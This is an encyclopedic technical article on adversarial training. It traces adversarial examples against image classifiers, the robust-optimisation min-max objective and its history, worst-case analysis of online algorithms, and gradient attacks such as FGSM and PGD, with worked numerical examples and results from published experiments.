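# Adversarial training against worst-case inputs: from bounded perturbations to fully constructed instances

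## Background: inputs, losses and the meaning of worst case

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model to inputs that an adversary has chosen to make it fail. The adversary is usually a search procedure that looks for inputs on which the current model does badly. The trainer adjusts the model to do better on them, and the search starts again. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where the adversary may alter a given picture only slightly, so the "worst case" is the most damaging slight change. Some have since applied it to algorithms that must perform well on every possible input. There the adversary may construct the whole input, and the worst case is the input on which the algorithm performs worst.

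### Training on the average

In supervised learning, a computer derives a rule from examples x, each with a label y that gives the right answer. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for physicists, gives the example of a particle detector. Here x is a list of sensor readings, y is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton, and a simulator supplies as many labelled examples as the physicist wants. The model is a function with adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network are its weights and biases.

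A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's output on x is when the right answer is y. The most obvious loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. Trainers usually prefer a smoother one, because the standard training procedure needs a slope to follow. With n training examples, the average loss is

(L(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, xₙ, yₙ)) / n

and training means finding parameters that make this number small. Gradient descent does so step by step: it computes how the average would change with each parameter, moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The textbook name for the whole approach, as in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is empirical risk minimisation. Afterwards the trainer measures the loss again on a separate test set. If it is still low, the model will probably do well on further inputs from the same source, on average.

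An average gives a rare input very little weight. A classifier that errs on one image in 10,000 has an error rate of 0.01%, however bad the error. Inputs that never appear in the data get no weight at all, and these are nearly all the possible inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. With 256 possible grey levels per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images of that size. Almost all of them look like static, but some look just like digits and are still absent from the collection. Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013) that minimising risk puts little constraint on a classifier's output in regions where data hardly ever fall. A low test error is therefore no evidence that the classifier is right in those regions.

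### Adversarial examples

This matters mainly because some people choose inputs deliberately. Spammers, for example, have a motive to look for emails that a filter misclassifies. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) dates research on the problem to about 2004, when early studies showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Biggio and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. Their attack starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient of the classifier's score towards "legitimate", while staying within a set distance of the original. It easily evaded detectors of malware in PDF files.

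People were surprised by how small a change to an image could make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They called the results adversarial examples, meaning inputs chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. In one demonstration, they altered a random selection of photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell the difference, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

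Their measurements on MNIST show how much the average case and the worst case can differ. One small network made no errors on its training images and misclassified 1.64% of the test images. Yet every training image had an altered version that the network misclassified, and these changes averaged only 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Someone who tested the network only with random noise would therefore have concluded that it was very stable.

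Adversarial examples made for one network also fool others some of the time, which suggests that they do not exploit purely accidental flaws of one network. Szegedy and colleagues tested images altered to fool one network on other networks. Between two networks of similar design, the error rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, compared with 100% on the network under attack. Some adversarial examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

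*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples with little more than arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an adversary can shift each pixel by at most ε, and shifts it up by ε where the weight is positive and down by ε where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the total in the same direction. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by εmn, which is 196m for a 784-pixel digit and ε = 0.25. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and with weights of equal size the total would typically move by only εm√n, or 7m. The chosen shifts therefore have 28 times the effect of random shifts of the same size.

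A simple classifier that told 3s from 7s behaved as this sum predicts. It erred on 1.6% of ordinary images, and on 99% once Goodfellow and colleagues had shifted the pixels in this way by 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits easy for people to read. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. They supported this by fooling GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with a shift of only 0.007 per pixel. The experiment is good evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

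The problem persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) supports its title with a theoretical result about convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition. In practice, the most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classifies 93.6% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255.

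### Algorithms and their instances

Worst-case analysis of algorithms is much older than the study of adversarial examples. In algorithm design, an instance is one complete input, such as a full list to sort, though machine-learning textbooks sometimes use the word for a single example x. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) defines worst-case analysis as summarizing an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. For example, InsertionSort takes about n steps to sort a list of n items that is already in order, but up to about n² steps if it isn't. MergeSort takes about n log n steps whatever the order. InsertionSort is faster on sorted lists, but worst-case analysis ranks MergeSort higher because it compares only their slowest cases.

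Unlike a sorting routine, which receives the whole list at once, an online algorithm receives its input piece by piece. It must act on each piece before the next arrives, and it cannot undo the action later. For example, each time a user types a query into a search engine, advertisers bid for the advertising slot and the engine must immediately decide whose advertisement to show.

Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, illustrate the difficulty with two bidders, A and B, who each have a budget of 1. Both bid 1 on the first ad. Suppose the algorithm gives it to A and collects 1. Only A bids on the second ad, but A has no money left, so the total stays at 1. If the whole sequence were known in advance, the algorithm could give the first ad to B and the second to A, and collect 2.

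Favouring B instead would not solve the problem. In another instance, identical up to the first decision, only B bids on the second ad, and an algorithm that favours B earns 1 out of 2. Turning both bidders away at first doesn't help either, since the second ad brings in at most 1. So for any rule that doesn't use randomness, an adversary can find an instance on which the rule earns no more than half of what was possible. More computing power would make no difference, because the algorithm must make its first decision before it knows who will bid on the second ad.

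The standard measure of this kind of shortfall is the competitive ratio, which *Resource Augmentation* (2020) traces to work by Sleator and Tarjan in 1985. For an algorithm A and an instance I, let V(A, I) be the algorithm's result divided by the best result possible with the whole input known. If the algorithm makes random choices, we use its average result over those choices as the numerator. The competitive ratio is V(A, I) at the worst instance. When the result is revenue, as in the advertising example, the ratio is at most 1 and higher is better. A fixed rule in the two-bidder case can't achieve a ratio above 1/2.

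An algorithm can guarantee that half. The two-bidder case is an instance of online bipartite matching, in which each bidder can take one item. A greedy rule gives each arriving item to any free bidder who wants it. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *An Economic-Based Analysis of RANKING for Online Bipartite Matching*, note that greedy always makes at least half as many matches as the best assignment. If greedy missed a match in the best assignment, it had already used that bidder or gave that item to someone else. Each greedy match can therefore block at most two matches in the best assignment, so the best assignment has at most twice as many. Randomised algorithms can do better, and Huang, Tang and Wajc (2024), in *Online Matching*, give the best achievable ratio for this problem as 1 − 1/e, about 0.63.

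When bids are small relative to budgets, an algorithm can also hedge. Suppose A and B have budgets of 100 each, and two groups of 100 ads arrive in place of the two single ads, with every bid still at 1. An algorithm that gives the whole first group to A may end up with 100 out of a possible 200. If it splits the first group evenly, it earns 100 from that group and another 50 from whichever bidder bids on the second group, for a total of 150. Bids are similarly small relative to budgets in AdWords, the budgeted advertising problem that Zuzic and colleagues study.

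For costs, by contrast, the ratio is at least 1, and lower is better. The classic example is a computer's cache, a small fast memory with room for k pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache (a miss), the computer must fetch it from slow memory and discard another page to make room. An adversary with k + 1 pages to choose from can defeat any fixed rule for discarding pages by always requesting the page that isn't in the cache, so that every request is a miss. A planner who knew the whole sequence of requests would miss at most about one in k. The competitive ratio of any fixed rule is therefore at least k. Roughgarden compares the assumption behind such results to Murphy's law, because the adversary picks the instance knowing the algorithm.

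### Two meanings of worst case

For image classifiers, the search for a worst case starts from data. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let an adversary add a perturbation δ of size at most ε to each example x. The perturbation set S(x) contains every input the adversary can reach this way. Training tries to minimize the highest loss within S(x), averaged over examples. This kind of worst case is therefore still averaged over typical examples, and images far from every example don't affect it.

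The worst of all possible instances determines the competitive ratio, which involves no starting example and no average over instances. Zuzic and colleagues describe this as the extreme case in which the adversary may perturb an example without limit, which amounts to constructing a new instance from scratch.

The example with two bidders shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose A always returns for the second ad in the available data. The rule "give the first ad to B, then each later ad to the highest bidder who can still pay" earns 2 out of 2 on the recorded instance. If an adversary can change every bid by up to 0.1, with no bid above 1, A still bids at least 0.9 on the second ad and B at most 0.1. The rule's choices are still the best ones, so its ratio stays at 1. If the adversary can write any instance, it can make B return instead of A, which lowers the rule's ratio to 1/2.

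## The robust optimisation objective

Bounded adversarial training comes down to one formula. It takes the average loss of ordinary training and replaces each loss in it with the highest one the adversary can cause within the perturbation set S(x):

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where x + δ must lie in S(x)

The trainer first chooses what S(x) contains. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every input in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) sets the ordinary and robust formulas side by side and uses an ℓ2 ball, which limits the straight-line distance between x and x + δ. This lets the adversary change a few pixels a lot if it barely changes the others. When ε is 0, either ball contains only x, and the formula reduces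 to ordinary training.

In the inner maximisation, the parameters θ stay fixed while the adversary searches over δ for the allowed input with the highest loss. The label also stays fixed, so if x is a 3, x + δ still counts as a 3. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to requesting labels for new points from a rule that copies them from nearby points. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses θ to lower the average of these highest losses. The order of moves favours the adversary because it picks the perturbation after seeing both the model and the example, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) points out.

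Because the maximum is inside the average, every example has its own adversary. Suppose the data consist of two images, and the adversary can either brighten or darken each one. Brightening raises the loss on the first image to 3 and leaves the second at 0, while darkening does the opposite. Adversarial training uses the worst loss for each image, so the average is 3. An adversary that had to apply the same change to both could reach only 1.5, and a model robust to that shared change could still have a damaging change near every image. Separate adversaries also simplify the computation, since the search around one image doesn't depend on any other. The objective still averages the worst losses, so training can accept a high loss on one image in exchange for lower losses on others.

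### From Wald to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a 1939 paper, Wald treated estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis as the same kind of problem, in which a statistician sees data, makes a decision, and suffers a loss that depends on the decision and the true state of the world. Schneeweiss's *Abraham Wald* (2005) sets out the resulting theory. The risk of a decision rule in a given state is its expected loss there, and a minimax rule is one whose highest risk over all states is as low as possible. Suppose one rule has a risk of 1 in one state and 7 in the other, while a second has a risk of 5 in both. The second is the minimax choice, even though the first does better on average if the states are equally likely.

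Schneeweiss describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which the statistician's loss is Nature's gain. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Freeman (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Abraham Wald*, reports some dispute over how much the idea owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Wald's formula takes the maximum over states after averaging over the random data, so Nature chooses once for all the data, whereas adversarial training takes the maximum before averaging, so the adversary chooses again for each example.

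Operations researchers later applied worst-case reasoning to planning problems. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recount that planners in the 1950s began to minimise expected cost, which requires knowing the probability of every outcome and computing an average that may take a lot of computation. In 1973, Soyster proposed dropping the probabilities. The planner instead states a set of possible values for the uncertain data and picks the decision with the best worst-case result over that set. Few people took this up until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui, Nemirovski and others developed it into the field of robust optimisation. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, call data described only by a set of possible values "uncertain-but-bounded".

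A robust plan has to satisfy its constraints for every value in the set, which usually means infinitely many constraints. Sometimes most of them are redundant. If a factory must buy 10 tonnes of steel within its budget and the price per tonne may be anything from 900 to 1,100 dollars, only the price of 1,100 matters. *Robust Optimization*, the 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, is the standard reference. According to a review from the Mathematical Association of America, it shows how to rewrite a problem with infinitely many constraints as a finite convex one in many cases. Standard software can solve convex problems reliably because any local optimum is also a global one. Neural networks don't have this convex structure.

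Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, connected adversarial training to robust optimisation. They explain that robust optimisation needs a bound because no decision can do well if the data may change arbitrarily. They gave each training example its own uncertainty set, equivalent to S(x), and minimised the sum of the worst losses. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on images with every pixel shifted by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Shaham and colleagues showed that this shift exactly solves the inner maximisation if a linear approximation around x replaces the loss. Other uncertainty sets lead to different attacks. For example, with an ℓ1 ball, which limits the total size of the changes, the best step alters only one or a few pixels.

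Finding the true maximum is intractable in general, so Shaham and colleagues approximated it with a single step. For each batch of examples, their algorithm moves the inputs once in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the parameters once in the direction that lowers it. They expected this to take about twice as long as ordinary training. It made their networks more robust to existing adversarial examples and more accurate on the original test data.

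Huang, Xu and colleagues posed the same min-max problem that year in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015). Goodfellow and colleagues had minimised an equal mix of the loss on the original image and the loss on the shifted one. Huang and colleagues objected that no theoretical analysis showed that classifiers trained on such losses were robust, so they preferred to make robustness itself the objective.

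Huang and colleagues also showed how to train on the worst-case loss. The worst input depends on the parameters θ, but they proved that, under mild conditions on the loss, the trainer almost never needs to work out how that input changes with θ. The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst input. The trainer can therefore find that input, treat it as a normal training example, and take the usual gradient step. The proof assumes that the adversary has found the exact maximum.

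Mądry and colleagues made this formula the centre of their 2017 paper, and it is now the standard definition. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) still introduces adversarially robust training with it, citing both Huang and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues. The formula is appealing partly because it treats attacks and defences as two halves of one problem. Every attack is a method for the inner maximisation, so researchers can compare two attacks by which finds the higher loss within the same S(x). Training is the outer minimisation, and a stronger attack gives the trainer a better estimate of the loss to be lowered.

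The other attraction is that the guarantee comes before the method. Many earlier defences targeted known attacks, so a new attack might break them. Mądry and colleagues first specified which changes the model should withstand, then chose an algorithm, using projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner step. If the loss is low on all of S(x), no change within the set can fool the model, including changes found by future attacks.

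### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation can be solved with simple arithmetic. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) predicts +1 when the weighted sum of the features is positive and −1 when it is negative. On x = (1, 1, 1), the sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The margin is this sum multiplied by the correct label, so a negative margin means a mistake. If the correct label is +1, the margin is 1.5.

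As with the 3s and 7s, the worst change within an ℓ∞ ball shifts every feature by ε, here in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights. The table also gives the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), a common smooth measure of error.

| ε | Worst input | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
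| 0.3 | (0.7, 1.3, 0.7) | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.83 |

The answer stays correct as long as ε is below 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. The trainer can raise that limit by changing the weights. With w = (1.5, 0, 0), the margin on x is still 1.5, but the absolute weights add up to only 1.5, so an adversary with ε = 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.75. Halving all the original weights would leave the limit at 0.43, because the margin and the adversary's effect on it would both halve.

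The result resembles L1 regularisation, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of the sum of their absolute values to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in adversarial training the same sum appears inside the loss, where it reduces the margin. The difference shows once the classifier becomes confident. At ε = 0.3, multiplying all three original weights by ten raises the worst margin from 0.45 to 4.5 and lowers the loss from 0.49 to 0.01, so the adversary now adds almost nothing to the loss. An L1 penalty would have become ten times as large. At ε = 0.5, where the adversary makes the classifier give the wrong answer, the same multiplication increases the loss from 0.83 to 2.58.

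An L1 penalty can therefore greatly overestimate the damage the corresponding adversary can do. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. With an L1 penalty on the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training error stayed above 5%.

In linear regression, where the model predicts a number, the resemblance is closer. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst squared error within an ℓ∞ ball is exactly (|y − w·x| + ε × the sum of the absolute weights)². They used adversarial training and the lasso, which is ordinary regression plus an L1 penalty, to predict disease progression in 442 diabetes patients from ten measurements such as age and blood pressure. As they increased ε in one method and the penalty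 in the other, the weights followed almost identical paths. With an ℓ2 ball, the results were closer to ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends this work to kernel models, which can fit curves.

Ribeiro and colleagues also worked out what happens when ε is very small or very large. When the model has more weights than there are examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. For any ε up to a certain threshold, adversarial training finds the smallest of these, so reducing ε further doesn't change the weights. Above a second, higher threshold, the best weights are all zero and the model's prediction doesn't depend on its input. With a single example, this happens once ε reaches the size of the largest feature, because the adversary can then set every feature to zero, leaving no information to base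 a prediction on.

Training may never converge, even if the inner problem is solved exactly. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* proves this even for a linear classifier, modelling training as a game in which the trainer and the adversary take turns playing their best response.

### Bounding the whole distribution

A planner who prepares for the worst value in a set may be too cautious, because a very unlikely value counts as much as a likely one. Kuhn and colleagues describe distributionally robust optimisation, which they date to work by Herbert Scarf in 1958, as a compromise. The planner considers a set of probability distributions and minimises the average loss under the worst of them. As in Wald's theory, the average is taken first and then the maximum.

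*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) applied this to neural networks. The adversary may move the whole data distribution by up to a set Wasserstein distance ρ. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one into the other. Because ρ limits only the average, the adversary can move some examples further by moving others less.

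The linear classifier above shows the effect of sharing the budget. Suppose the data contain x, with a margin of 1.5, and a second example with a margin of 3.5. If the adversary may change each by at most 0.4, their margins fall to 0.1 and 2.1, and the classifier still gets both right. If the limit of 0.4 applies only to the average change, the adversary can move x by 0.5 and the second example by 0.3, and the classifier gets x wrong. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this by leaving alone images the network already misclassifies, which saves the budget for others.

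When the exponent p in the Wasserstein distance is set to infinity, the distance measures the largest movement of any example instead of an average. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that the two kinds of bound then give the same worst average loss, the one in Mądry and colleagues' formula. In this case the adversary can't transfer budget between examples, so it gains nothing by coordinating its choices across them. For finite p, the distributional adversary is strictly stronger at the same budget.

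For a deep network, the exact distributional problem is intractable for an arbitrary ρ. Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a price. Their adversary maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − γ × (cost of moving x to x′)

where the trainer sets the price γ. The benefit comes from the shape of this function. The loss on its own may have many peaks, and a search can get stuck on a low one. If the loss is smooth, its upward curvature has a limit, and a high enough price outweighs that curvature everywhere. The function then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues could therefore prove that their training converges (in general to a point where the slope is zero, which need not be the best one), and could compute an upper limit on the worst average loss for any ρ. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, much like other adversarial methods.

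This method works only if the penalty γ is high, which limits the adversary to small changes. The network also needs smooth components, which rules out the popular ReLU because it has a kink at zero. Fixing γ also means giving up direct control over the budget ρ. Bai and colleagues point out that a given γ corresponds to some budget, but not necessarily the one the trainer intended. They instead use an approximation for a stated budget to briefly fine-tune CIFAR-10 networks that are already robust. This improved the networks' resistance to distributional attacks while preserving their resistance to ordinary ones. The gains were smaller for networks already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

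### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the model rests on several premises. The first is that the attack stays within S(x). *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) notes that solving the min-max problem should give robustness against the specific attacker the trainer has modelled by choosing a distance and budget. The linear classifier withstands every change of up to 0.3 per feature, which may add up to 0.9 over the three features. Lowering only the first feature by 0.8 is a smaller total change, but it reduces the margin by 1.6 and makes the answer wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee because the change lies outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3.

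What a robustness guarantee covers depends on where the adversary acts. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which the adversary perturbs the output of an inner layer of the network. A guarantee for this version covers changes to that layer's output, and whether it covers a given change to the pixels depends on how the earlier layers transform that change.

The loss must also be low for the particular example, but the objective controls only the average. With the logistic loss, a wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so if the worst-case loss averages 0.1, up to 14% of the images could still have adversarial examples nearby. The guarantee extends to almost all of the images only as the average approaches zero. Even then, it covers only the examples in the average. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that adversarially trained models often make much larger errors on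 new examples under attack than they did during training.

The most difficult premise is that the adversary has found the maximum. The loss an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so if the attack fails to fool the model, a better search might still succeed within the same S(x). The exact formula removes this doubt for linear models. For networks with ReLUs, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, a result they credit essentially to Katz and colleagues. No known efficient method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. However, the proof concerns the worst possible parameters, so the networks people actually train could still be easier.

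A trainer who relies on a search therefore minimises an estimate that may be too low. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness even against a particular type of adversary with a budget of ε. Mądry and colleagues concede that their experiments don't rule out isolated inputs with a much higher loss than PGD finds, but they argue that such inputs would be hard to find with any gradient-based attack.

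## Solving the bounded problem with gradient attacks

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the adversary's best perturbation. A deep network has no such formula, so the trainer has to search for one, usually with gradients, which are also used to fit the network. The attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower it.

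### From one step to many

The simplest attack takes one step. It is the shift that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and its usual name is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one slope per pixel. The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves the full distance ε, even if its slope is tiny.

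The slope at x describes the loss only close to x. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss until the change reaches 3, then lowers it, and at a change of 8 the loss is below its starting value. With ε = 8, FGSM jumps straight to 8 and misses the peak. An attack that moves by 2 and then measures the slope again would go to 2, then alternate between 4 and 2, staying within 1 of the peak.

Projected gradient descent works in this way:

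xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside S(x) with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel's change to at most ε. The method is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss, as Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) explain in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*.

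When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. For each batch of images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. With θ fixed, compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Add 2 to each pixel with a positive slope and subtract 2 from each pixel with a negative one.
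4. Clip any pixel that is now more than 8 from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the altered images, and use it for one ordinary update of θ.

The projection in step 4 matters because seven steps of 2 add up to 14, which exceeds the limit of 8. Take a pixel with an original value of 100 and a random start at 103. If its slope stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108 and keeps it there. Without the projection it would end at 117, and the network would be training against a much stronger adversary than the trainer specified. The larger total is useful because it lets a pixel that starts at −8 reach +6, whereas steps adding up to 8 would take it no further than its original value.

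The search makes training much slower because each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. With seven-step PGD, each batch takes eight such passes instead of one. Goodwin and colleagues timed this for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, using an ℓ2 ball. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours on two graphics processors, and training with seven-step PGD took 9.1 hours.

"Free" adversarial training saves time by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the parameters, then updating both at once. It reuses each batch several times so that the perturbation can grow, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data. Taking only one step from a random start also saves time, and cut training to 2.9 hours in Goodwin and colleagues' comparison. The resulting networks were more accurate than the seven-step ones under small perturbations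 and less accurate under large ones. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes replacing the search for a perturbation with a penalty on the network's response along the directions it amplifies most. The trainer can work out these directions from the pattern of active units, without computing gradients for the pixels.

### Danskin's theorem

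The update in step 6 treats the altered images as fixed data, although the attack would have produced different images for a different θ. Huang and colleagues had proved that this shortcut is valid under mild conditions. The general result behind it is Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, which applies when the adversary chooses from a closed and bounded set and the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. If a single perturbation gives the highest loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. If several perturbations tie, then as θ starts to move in some direction, the worst-case loss changes at the highest of the rates at which their losses change.

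The trainer therefore doesn't need to differentiate through the attack's seven steps. For example, at ε = 0.3, the worst input for the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) is (0.7, 1.3, 0.7), with a margin of 0.45. If the trainer raises the first weight by 0.1 and keeps this input fixed, the margin grows by 0.1 × 0.7, to 0.52. Solving the adversary's problem again gives the same margin, 1.6 − 0.3 × 3.6 = 0.52.

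Neural networks break the theorem's conditions. ReLU units and max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several values, put kinks in the loss, where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. More seriously, PGD finds local peaks, not necessarily the highest one. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local peak is still the maximum within some smaller region, so the update lowers the worst loss in that region. That guarantee is much weaker than lowering the worst loss in the whole ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation can be useless or even zero, which stops training.

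Even when the adversary finds the exact maximum, a gradient step can raise the worst-case loss if several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Cevher (2023) gives a simple counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Let the loss be θδ, where θ is the only parameter and the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so the adversary can pick δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. The trainer then lowers θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss because the adversary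 can switch to δ = −1.

The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but this doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction, as the proof assumed. At a kink like the one in |θ|, the loss rises in both directions. Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several worst-case perturbations and looking for a direction that lowers the loss at all of them. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training. But PGD training still did better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values inside a network, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. So Danskin's theorem is a good reason to try the usual update, but the evidence that this update works for deep networks comes from experiments.

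### The experiments of 2017

The loss of a deep network can have many peaks within the ball, and PGD climbs one near its starting point. To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starts, until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball. It seems that many different perturbations do about equal damage, and that a single run of PGD usually finds one of them.

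This is why Mądry and colleagues expected other gradient-based attacks to do little better than PGD. A network trained to withstand PGD should then withstand all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which protects only against adversaries with limited computing time. The experiment is strong evidence about typical peaks but weaker evidence about rare ones. If only one starting point in a million led to a much higher peak, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time.

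The size of the network also mattered. A robust classifier has to keep the whole ball around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which may require a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network for MNIST and kept doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits from ordinary images gave the same answer for every image when trained with PGD. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy under a 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

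The choice of training attack made a much bigger difference. The table shows the accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 after training on three kinds of images.

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained with FGSM was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations and uses the correct label to compute them, so the network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object. This does not help against a different attack. The problem is less severe at small ε, because the loss is often close to linear across the ball and FGSM finds nearly the same inputs as PGD.

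One-step training can also collapse partway through. Cevher reports a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM whose accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 42.6% and fell to 1.5% by the end of training. Its accuracy under FGSM stayed at 94% throughout, so testing only with FGSM would not have revealed the collapse.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. An ordinary network of the same design dropped to 6.4% under FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, the layer ignored any pixel darker than a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels made no difference. They also tried to build such features into a network by hand, without adversarial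 training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

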